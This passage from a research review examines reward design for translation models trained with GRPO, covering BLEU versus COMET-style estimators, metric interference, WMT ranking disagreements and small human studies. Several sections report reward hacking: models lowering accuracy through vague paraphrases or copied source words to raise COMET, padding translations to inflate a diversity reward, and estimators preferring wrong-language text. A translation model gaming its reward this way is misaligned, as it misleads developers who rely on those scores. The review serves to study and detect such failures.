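If human translations are available, a developer can add BLEU to the learned score. This safeguard works differently from semantic similarity, as the Portuguese sentence shows. With "The best food in the world is Portuguese" as the reference, and ignoring capitals and punctuation, sentence-level BLEU gives these scores:

| Output | BLEU |
|---|---|
| "The best food in the world is Portuguese" | 100 |
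| "The worst food in the world is Portuguese" | 71 |
| "Portuguese food is the best in the world" | 29 (with common smoothing) |
| The Portuguese source, copied | 0 |

The copy gets full marks on LaBSE but scores zero on BLEU. A single wrong word lowers BLEU by 29 points, though it might hardly change a sentence vector. If two translations in a GRPO group differ only in that word, the right one gets a clearly higher BLEU score. However, a faithful translation that is worded differently loses 71 points, so a group containing it and the "worst" version would push the model towards the error. Adding BLEU helps only if the learned score corrects for this.

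In *MT-R1-Zero*, Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared BLEU alone, COMET-Kiwi alone and the sum of the two as rewards. They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on 13,130 sentence pairs between English and Chinese, without a KL penalty. The table gives English-to-Chinese results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Reward | BLEU | COMET-Kiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 31.14 | 63.38 | 69.83 |
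| BLEU | 40.11 | 64.57 | 70.21 |
| COMET-Kiwi | 23.07 | 72.07 | 79.37 |
| Both | 40.97 | 69.43 | 76.36 |

When COMET-Kiwi was the only reward, BLEU fell by 8 points and XCOMET rose by 9.5. With BLEU and COMET-Kiwi together as rewards, the model kept about two thirds of the XCOMET gain and had the highest BLEU of all, even higher than when BLEU was the only reward. The same was true of the 3-billion-parameter model and of translation from Chinese to English.

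Feng and colleagues interpret the fall in BLEU as a change of style, because they think COMET-Kiwi encourages translations that are faithful but worded differently from the reference. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern in *Translation with Thought*, but they call it reward hacking and attribute it to vague paraphrases and words copied from the source. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 20,000 sentence pairs from ten collections, including laws, medical texts, software manuals and fiction. When COMET or COMET-Kiwi was the only measure of quality in the reward, that measure rose while BLEU fell rapidly. When they added BLEU to COMET in the reward, both scores rose together.

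Neither interpretation is well supported. Ye and colleagues show the fall in BLEU as a curve and don't count vague paraphrases or copied words. Feng and colleagues support their interpretation with a few examples and with XCOMET, which is related to the reward. Either a change of style or a loss of accuracy could lower BLEU in this way, and bilingual readers would have to compare the outputs to distinguish between these explanations.

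The type of text affects which explanation is more plausible. Legal and technical terms often have one established translation, so a different translation may be an error even if it keeps the general meaning. Ye and colleagues found that their final model sometimes identified the subject area correctly but used the wrong terminology. More of the difference could be harmless in news, which made up the training data in *MT-R1-Zero*.

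In Ye's experiment, BLEU fell even though COMET received the reference as input. So giving a learned metric a reference did not have the same effect as rewarding shared words directly.

### The cost to legitimate paraphrase

The drawback of BLEU is easier to see in literary translation, because varied wording is part of the task. In *Diversity-Aware Literary Machine Translation with Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, Yirmibeşoğlu Balal and Güngör (2026) trained Qwen3-14B with a weighted sum of BLEU, COMET, a length penalty and a reward for differing from the other translations in the group. For comparison, they set the diversity reward to zero and changed nothing else.

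For German to English, the diversity reward raised a standard measure of vocabulary range from 113.7 to 127.1 and lowered BLEU from 28.45 to 27.62. COMET, COMET-Kiwi and BLEURT changed by about 0.001. If those metrics are right, the model lost 0.8 BLEU points just for using more varied words, and a reward based on BLEU would discourage that variety. But the three metrics could also have missed small losses of meaning, so some of the new wordings may not have been faithful.

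The balance between BLEU and COMET also affected the results. In English-to-Turkish runs, Yirmibeşoğlu Balal and Güngör fixed the diversity and length weights and divided the remaining weight between these two quality scores.

| Weight of BLEU | Weight of COMET | BLEU | COMET | COMET-Kiwi | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 9.74 | 0.794 | 0.800 | 0.621 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.72 | 0.807 | 0.790 | 0.616 |

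Shifting reward weight to COMET raised the COMET score by 0.013, but scores on the two learned metrics outside the reward fell slightly. If the drop in BLEU had come only from better paraphrasing, those scores should have held steady or improved. The differences are small and come from single runs, but they suggest that the BLEU term was preventing some real loss of quality.

The diversity reward also needed a safeguard. In early experiments, the model raised it by writing longer translations, which contain more distinct word pairs. The researchers added a penalty of |ln(length of translation / length of reference)|, capped at 2, which penalizes translations twice as long as the reference and half as long equally. Like BLEU, the penalty requires a reference for every training sentence.

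### Adding similarity between whole sentences

Liu's experiment matched words, so it does not test a reward based on one vector per sentence. The Tibetan–Chinese ablation by Zhang and colleagues includes such a reward, but it compares the output with a reference translation, not with the source. When they added embedding similarity to BLEU and a language check, the final similarity fell from 0.638 to 0.618. Rewarding similarity therefore did not increase it, although a drop this small could be due to chance.

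The run with the highest similarity did not include BLEU in its reward. This does not show that BLEU made the translations less faithful, because adding BLEU reduces similarity's influence on the reward, and the ablation measured only similarity. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict the benefit of BLEU found in *MT-R1-Zero*.

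## Human judgements and independent metrics

Human judges have confirmed some of the gains from reward training but not others. They clearly preferred the translations produced after training for Traditional Chinese, with LaBSE and COMET-Kiwi as rewards, and for Kannada, with WALAR. They found no improvement for Bengali, Turkish and Polish, although automatic scores had risen. All these judges compared translations on overall quality, so their choices do not show whether the translations became more faithful.

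### Metric interference

A metric is less reliable when it scores translations that it was used to produce. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. The interference is direct when the metric is used to pick the final translation from several candidates, and indirect when it was used to train the model, for example by selecting training data or supplying a reward.

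Interference also affects related metrics because, as He and colleagues note, most open estimators and metrics were trained on the same WMT ratings. If the raters overlooked a type of error, all of these models may fail to detect it.

Pombal and colleagues measured direct interference with Tower-v2-7B, a language model built for translation. They generated 20 candidate translations of each sentence and applied minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which scores each candidate using the others as references and keeps the one with the best average score. The table gives their English-to-Chinese results.

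| Metric used to select | COMET-22 | COMET-Kiwi | XCOMET | BLEURT | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.22 | 81.23 | 87.27 | 72.89 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| COMET-22 | 88.38 | 81.95 | 87.95 | 72.55 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 81.65 | 87.61 | 74.33 | 38.91 | 39.14 |

Selecting with COMET-22 raised scores on all three COMET metrics, while BLEU fell by more than four points. A developer who looked only at the COMET metrics would see all three improve, but they are too closely related to count as three separate confirmations.

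The effect is also visible in individual sentences. When the team compared Tower-v2-7B with its 70B version, without using any metric for selection, COMET-22 and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences. When they compared Tower-v2-7B with and without COMET-22 selection, the two metrics moved in the same direction for only about 63%. Even sentences with no change in chrF tended to gain on COMET-22.

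Selecting translations with a language model judge can also raise that judge's ratings while lowering another metric. In Chinese-to-English translation, selecting with Prometheus 2 raised its own rating from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered COMET-22 from 81.58 to 80.78. A language model is therefore a more independent check if it was not used in the reward, as with Gemini in the WALAR experiments.

The selected translations may still have been better than ordinary output. Pombal and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people preferred translations chosen with quality metrics. Interference makes the measured size of a gain unreliable, but an inflated score can still include a real improvement. The team did not test reinforcement learning. They expect indirect interference to be weaker than direct interference, but a long training run can change a model's output much more than choosing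 among 20 candidates does.

### Automatic and human rankings in shared tasks

The 2024 WMT competition provides the clearest example of automatic metrics and human judges ranking systems differently. A Tower-v2 system that used COMET for MBR decoding came first in all 11 language pairs according to the metrics, but not according to the judges.

Pombal and colleagues then tested which metrics best reproduced the human rankings of this system against three leading language models of the time: GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They used soft pairwise accuracy, which compares the confidence that one system is better than another based on the metric's scores with the confidence based on human judgements. A score of 1 means full agreement.

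| Metric | Agreement with human judges |
|---|---|
| COMET-22, used by the system | 0.678 |
| MetricX | 0.652 |
| XCOMET | 0.648 |
| COMET-Kiwi | 0.648 |
| chrF | 0.456 |
| COMET-22, corrected | 0.685 |

Switching to a different learned metric did not help. chrF, the metric least related to COMET-22, did about as well as guessing, so independence from the reward does not make a metric accurate. The corrected version, which uses a translation's scores on the other metrics to predict its normal COMET-22 score, improved agreement only slightly.

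The evidence from 2025 is less direct. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that automatic scores may favour entries that used a quality estimator or MBR decoding to choose their translations, and states that the human ranking will replace the automatic one. It does not identify this bias in any particular system. A paper in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* (2025) describes a translation model trained on preferences derived from a quality estimator. Human evaluation supported the gains in automatic scores, so tuning to an estimator does not always produce translations that people like less.

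Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) describe an entry in the 2026 competition in *In the Blind*. They used estimators to choose among good translations for substitute references in language pairs that had no human ones. Seven models produced up to 26 candidates for each of 3,277 documents, and three estimators scored them.

The first selection method combined the rankings from MetricX-24 and COMET-Kiwi. A language identifier flagged 154 of the selected translations as being in the wrong language, though nine of these were correct Indonesian misidentified as Malay. For English to Kazakh, 54 of the 198 selected translations were in the wrong language, nearly all of them Russian. The pool already contained wrong-language candidates, and the estimators ranked them first, even though the models had not learned in training to exploit the estimators.

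Kanojia and colleagues then relied mainly on MetricX-24 and added a penalty for translations in the wrong language, which removed these errors. In human evaluation, the corrected selection matched the strongest entries where the method had kept a translation from a leading model, but scored up to 17 points lower on a 100-point scale where it had not. Leading models had contributed candidates for every language pair, so the estimator had probably rejected better translations.

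The team's tests on human ratings from 2025 help explain this. Across all the candidate translations, the three estimators agreed closely, mainly because they could all tell usable translations from broken ones. Among the 1,409 translations that people rated highest, the correlation with human scores was 0.50 for MetricX-24, 0.17 for XCOMET-XL and 0.07 for COMET-Kiwi-XL, a larger version of COMET-Kiwi.

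These correlations are low partly because the translations were all good, averaging 94 out of 100, which leaves little variation to predict. But the same difficulty arises in GRPO once a model translates well and its samples become similar in quality.

For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to have people evaluate all submitted systems except obvious outliers, instead of using automatic scores to eliminate weak ones. This should make it easier to see where metric scores differ from human judgements.

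### How independent COMET-22 and chrF++ are

COMET-22 is not fully independent of the reward used by Garcia-Estrada and colleagues, although they describe it that way. In a note to one of their tables, they write that it shares its architectural lineage with COMET-Kiwi. Overlapping research teams built both models for the 2022 WMT competition, and both learned from human ratings of WMT translations. COMET-22 also overrated wrong-language text in the experiments by He and colleagues, even though it had a reference translation.

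In the Japanese results, GRPO raised COMET-22 by 0.018, compared with 0.006 for three passes of supervised training, although supervised training produced the larger chrF++ gain (1.46 against 0.86). Garcia-Estrada and colleagues suggest that GRPO found translations with better semantic adequacy. Metric interference is another possible explanation, because only GRPO trained on a metric related to COMET-22. BERTScore, which is not trained on human ratings, also rose more with GRPO, but by a smaller margin (0.011 against 0.007), so some of the difference may be real.

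chrF++ is a more independent check because it only counts matching characters and words. In the MBR experiment, selecting with a learned metric lowered chrF, so it is reassuring that chrF++ rose after training on LaBSE and COMET-Kiwi. Pombal and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used COMET-Kiwi to choose training data. A small model trained on the selected English–Chinese pairs scored 2.5 points higher on COMET-22 than one trained on random pairs, but also 2.2 points higher on chrF and 4.5 on BLEU. When the reward's relatives and word overlap both improve, a real gain is the most plausible explanation.

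Even chrF++ had a mild influence on the final models, because Garcia-Estrada's team apparently used it to choose checkpoints.

chrF++ and BLEU also depend on the reference. *REBEAL* (2026) describes an experiment that ranked nine translation systems with correct references, then with references in which names had been exchanged. For chrF, the order changed in 8 of the 36 pairs of systems. For XCOMET-XXL and MetricX-24-XXL, it changed in two or three. Word overlap can therefore penalise a system for translating a name correctly when the reference has it wrong.

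References may also reflect the estimator's preferences. According to WMT (2026), any references in the 2026 metrics task will be machine translations that people have edited or that software has selected and reviewed. If a quality estimator chose the reference, a chrF++ score against it is not fully independent of that estimator.

### Three human studies

In three of the training studies, human judges compared translations from before and after reward training. They could choose either translation or call them equal.

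| Study and direction | Sentences | New model better | Equal | Starting model better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, English to Chinese | Not reported | 92.5%, including ties | – | 7.5% |
| He and colleagues, Chinese to English | Not reported | 87.3%, including ties | – | 12.7% |
| Garcia-Estrada and colleagues, English to Traditional Chinese | 50 | 68.0% | 24.0% | 8.0% |
| Garcia-Estrada and colleagues, English to Bengali | 45 | 20.0% | 48.9% | 31.1% |
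| Garcia-Estrada and colleagues, English to Turkish | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% | 42.0% |
| Garcia-Estrada and colleagues, English to Polish | 46 | 34.8% | 23.9% | 41.3% |
| Liu and colleagues, Azerbaijani to Portuguese | Not reported | 42% | 34% | 24% |
| Liu and colleagues, English to Kannada | Not reported | 51% | 39% | 10% |

He and colleagues had professional translators compare LLaMA-2-7B's translations before and after RAFT+, the version of training with length and language checks. The headline figures combine wins and ties, which makes them hard to interpret, since a model that training had not changed would score 100%. They do show that few translations got noticeably worse. The study did not compare RAFT+ with plain RAFT, so it doesn't measure the benefit of the checks alone.

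Garcia-Estrada and colleagues had one bilingual speaker with native or near-native command of the target language judge each sentence pair. The speakers saw the source and both translations in random order, without knowing which model had produced which. The new translations came from the 600-million-parameter model trained on the short schedule.

For Traditional Chinese, the percentages correspond to 34 votes for the new model and 4 for the old one, which is very unlikely to be chance. The reason for the preference is less clear. NLLB-200 tends to mix Traditional and Simplified characters, so an annotator could have preferred the new version for its script alone.

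For the other three languages combined, the new model received 46 votes and the old one 54, with 41 ties. This gives no sign of an overall improvement, although chrF++ rose for all three, by as much as 1.98 points for Bengali.

Liu and colleagues hired native speakers from a university laboratory and showed them the two translations in random order. The judges favoured WALAR in both directions, but the paper reports neither the number of sentences nor a significance test. The Azerbaijani–Portuguese result would be statistically significant with 100 sentences but not with 50, while the Kannada result would be significant with either number. The judges compared the full method only with the starting model, so the contribution of word matching cannot be determined from their votes.

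### What the smallest study could detect

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues left out ties and used a one-sided binomial test, which gives the probability that a fair coin would produce at least as many wins as the new model got. For Bengali, with 9 wins and 14 losses, this probability is p = 0.895. A value this high gives no evidence of improvement, but the test cannot establish harm, because it can only detect improvement.

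A one-sided test for harm on the same votes gives p = 0.20, and a two-sided test gives about 0.40. The Bengali result is therefore concerning but could easily be due to chance.

The study could also have missed a real improvement. Of the 23 votes that were not ties, the new model needed to win at least 16 to reach significance. If people preferred it in 60% of such cases, the test would have detected this only about 24% of the time. The even split for Turkish is similarly imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 66% for the new model's share of those votes. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues take the near-equal results for Turkish and Polish as a sign that training did no harm, but there are too few votes to rule out a moderate decline.

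They also propose that people generally do not notice chrF++ gains below about two points. Their results fit this idea, but four languages provide only weak support. The share of ties ranged from 16% for Turkish to 49% for Bengali, which may partly reflect how readily each annotator called two translations equal. For Bengali, they also suggest that training may have introduced changes that raise automatic scores without making the translation better for readers. Deciding between these two explanations would require more annotators per sentence.

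### Measuring adequacy separately

An overall preference combines adequacy and fluency, just as a direct assessment does. Suppose reward training makes 40 of 100 translations smoother, removes an important detail from 10 others and leaves the rest unchanged. The new model would be less faithful than the old one, but judges who notice every change would still prefer it by 40 votes to 10, which is similar to the result for Kannada.

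Judges may also miss details lost in translation, as the raters of Behnke's English–German translations often did. A preference study could therefore miss the same errors as the ratings used to train the estimator.

The human ratings of accuracy in the HOMURA study and of hallucinations in Dale's experiment came closer to measuring adequacy, but neither study compared models trained with and without a similarity reward.

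1. **Train matched models.** They start from the same model and differ only in the reward: a quality estimator alone, the estimator with LaBSE, and the estimator with simple language and length checks. The researchers keep late checkpoints as well as the best ones, because over-optimisation may appear only after long training.
2. **Mark errors of meaning.** Bilingual judges see the source and one translation, without knowing which model produced it. They mark every addition, omission and mistranslation, and say whether it is minor or major. At least two judges check each sentence, so that the researchers can estimate how many errors one judge would miss.
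3. **Rate fluency separately.** Other judges see only the translation and rate how natural it is. If fluency rises while errors of meaning increase, the model has learned to write fluent but unfaithful text.
4. **Test for change in both directions.** The main result is the share of translations with a major error of meaning. A two-sided test can detect either an increase or a decrease.

Such a study would need many more sentences than existing studies have used. If reward training doubled the rate of major errors from 5% to 10%, a comparison of two separate samples would need about 435 translations from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. In a sample of 50, the expected number of major errors would rise from two or three to five. If every model translated the same source sentences, the number needed would usually be smaller.

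A random sample shows how common the errors are in ordinary text, but it may contain few names, numbers or negations. The researchers could add a second set of sentences with many of these and report its results separately. They could also add sentences for which COMET-Kiwi and LaBSE rank the candidate translations differently, because that is where adding LaBSE to the reward changes what the model learns.
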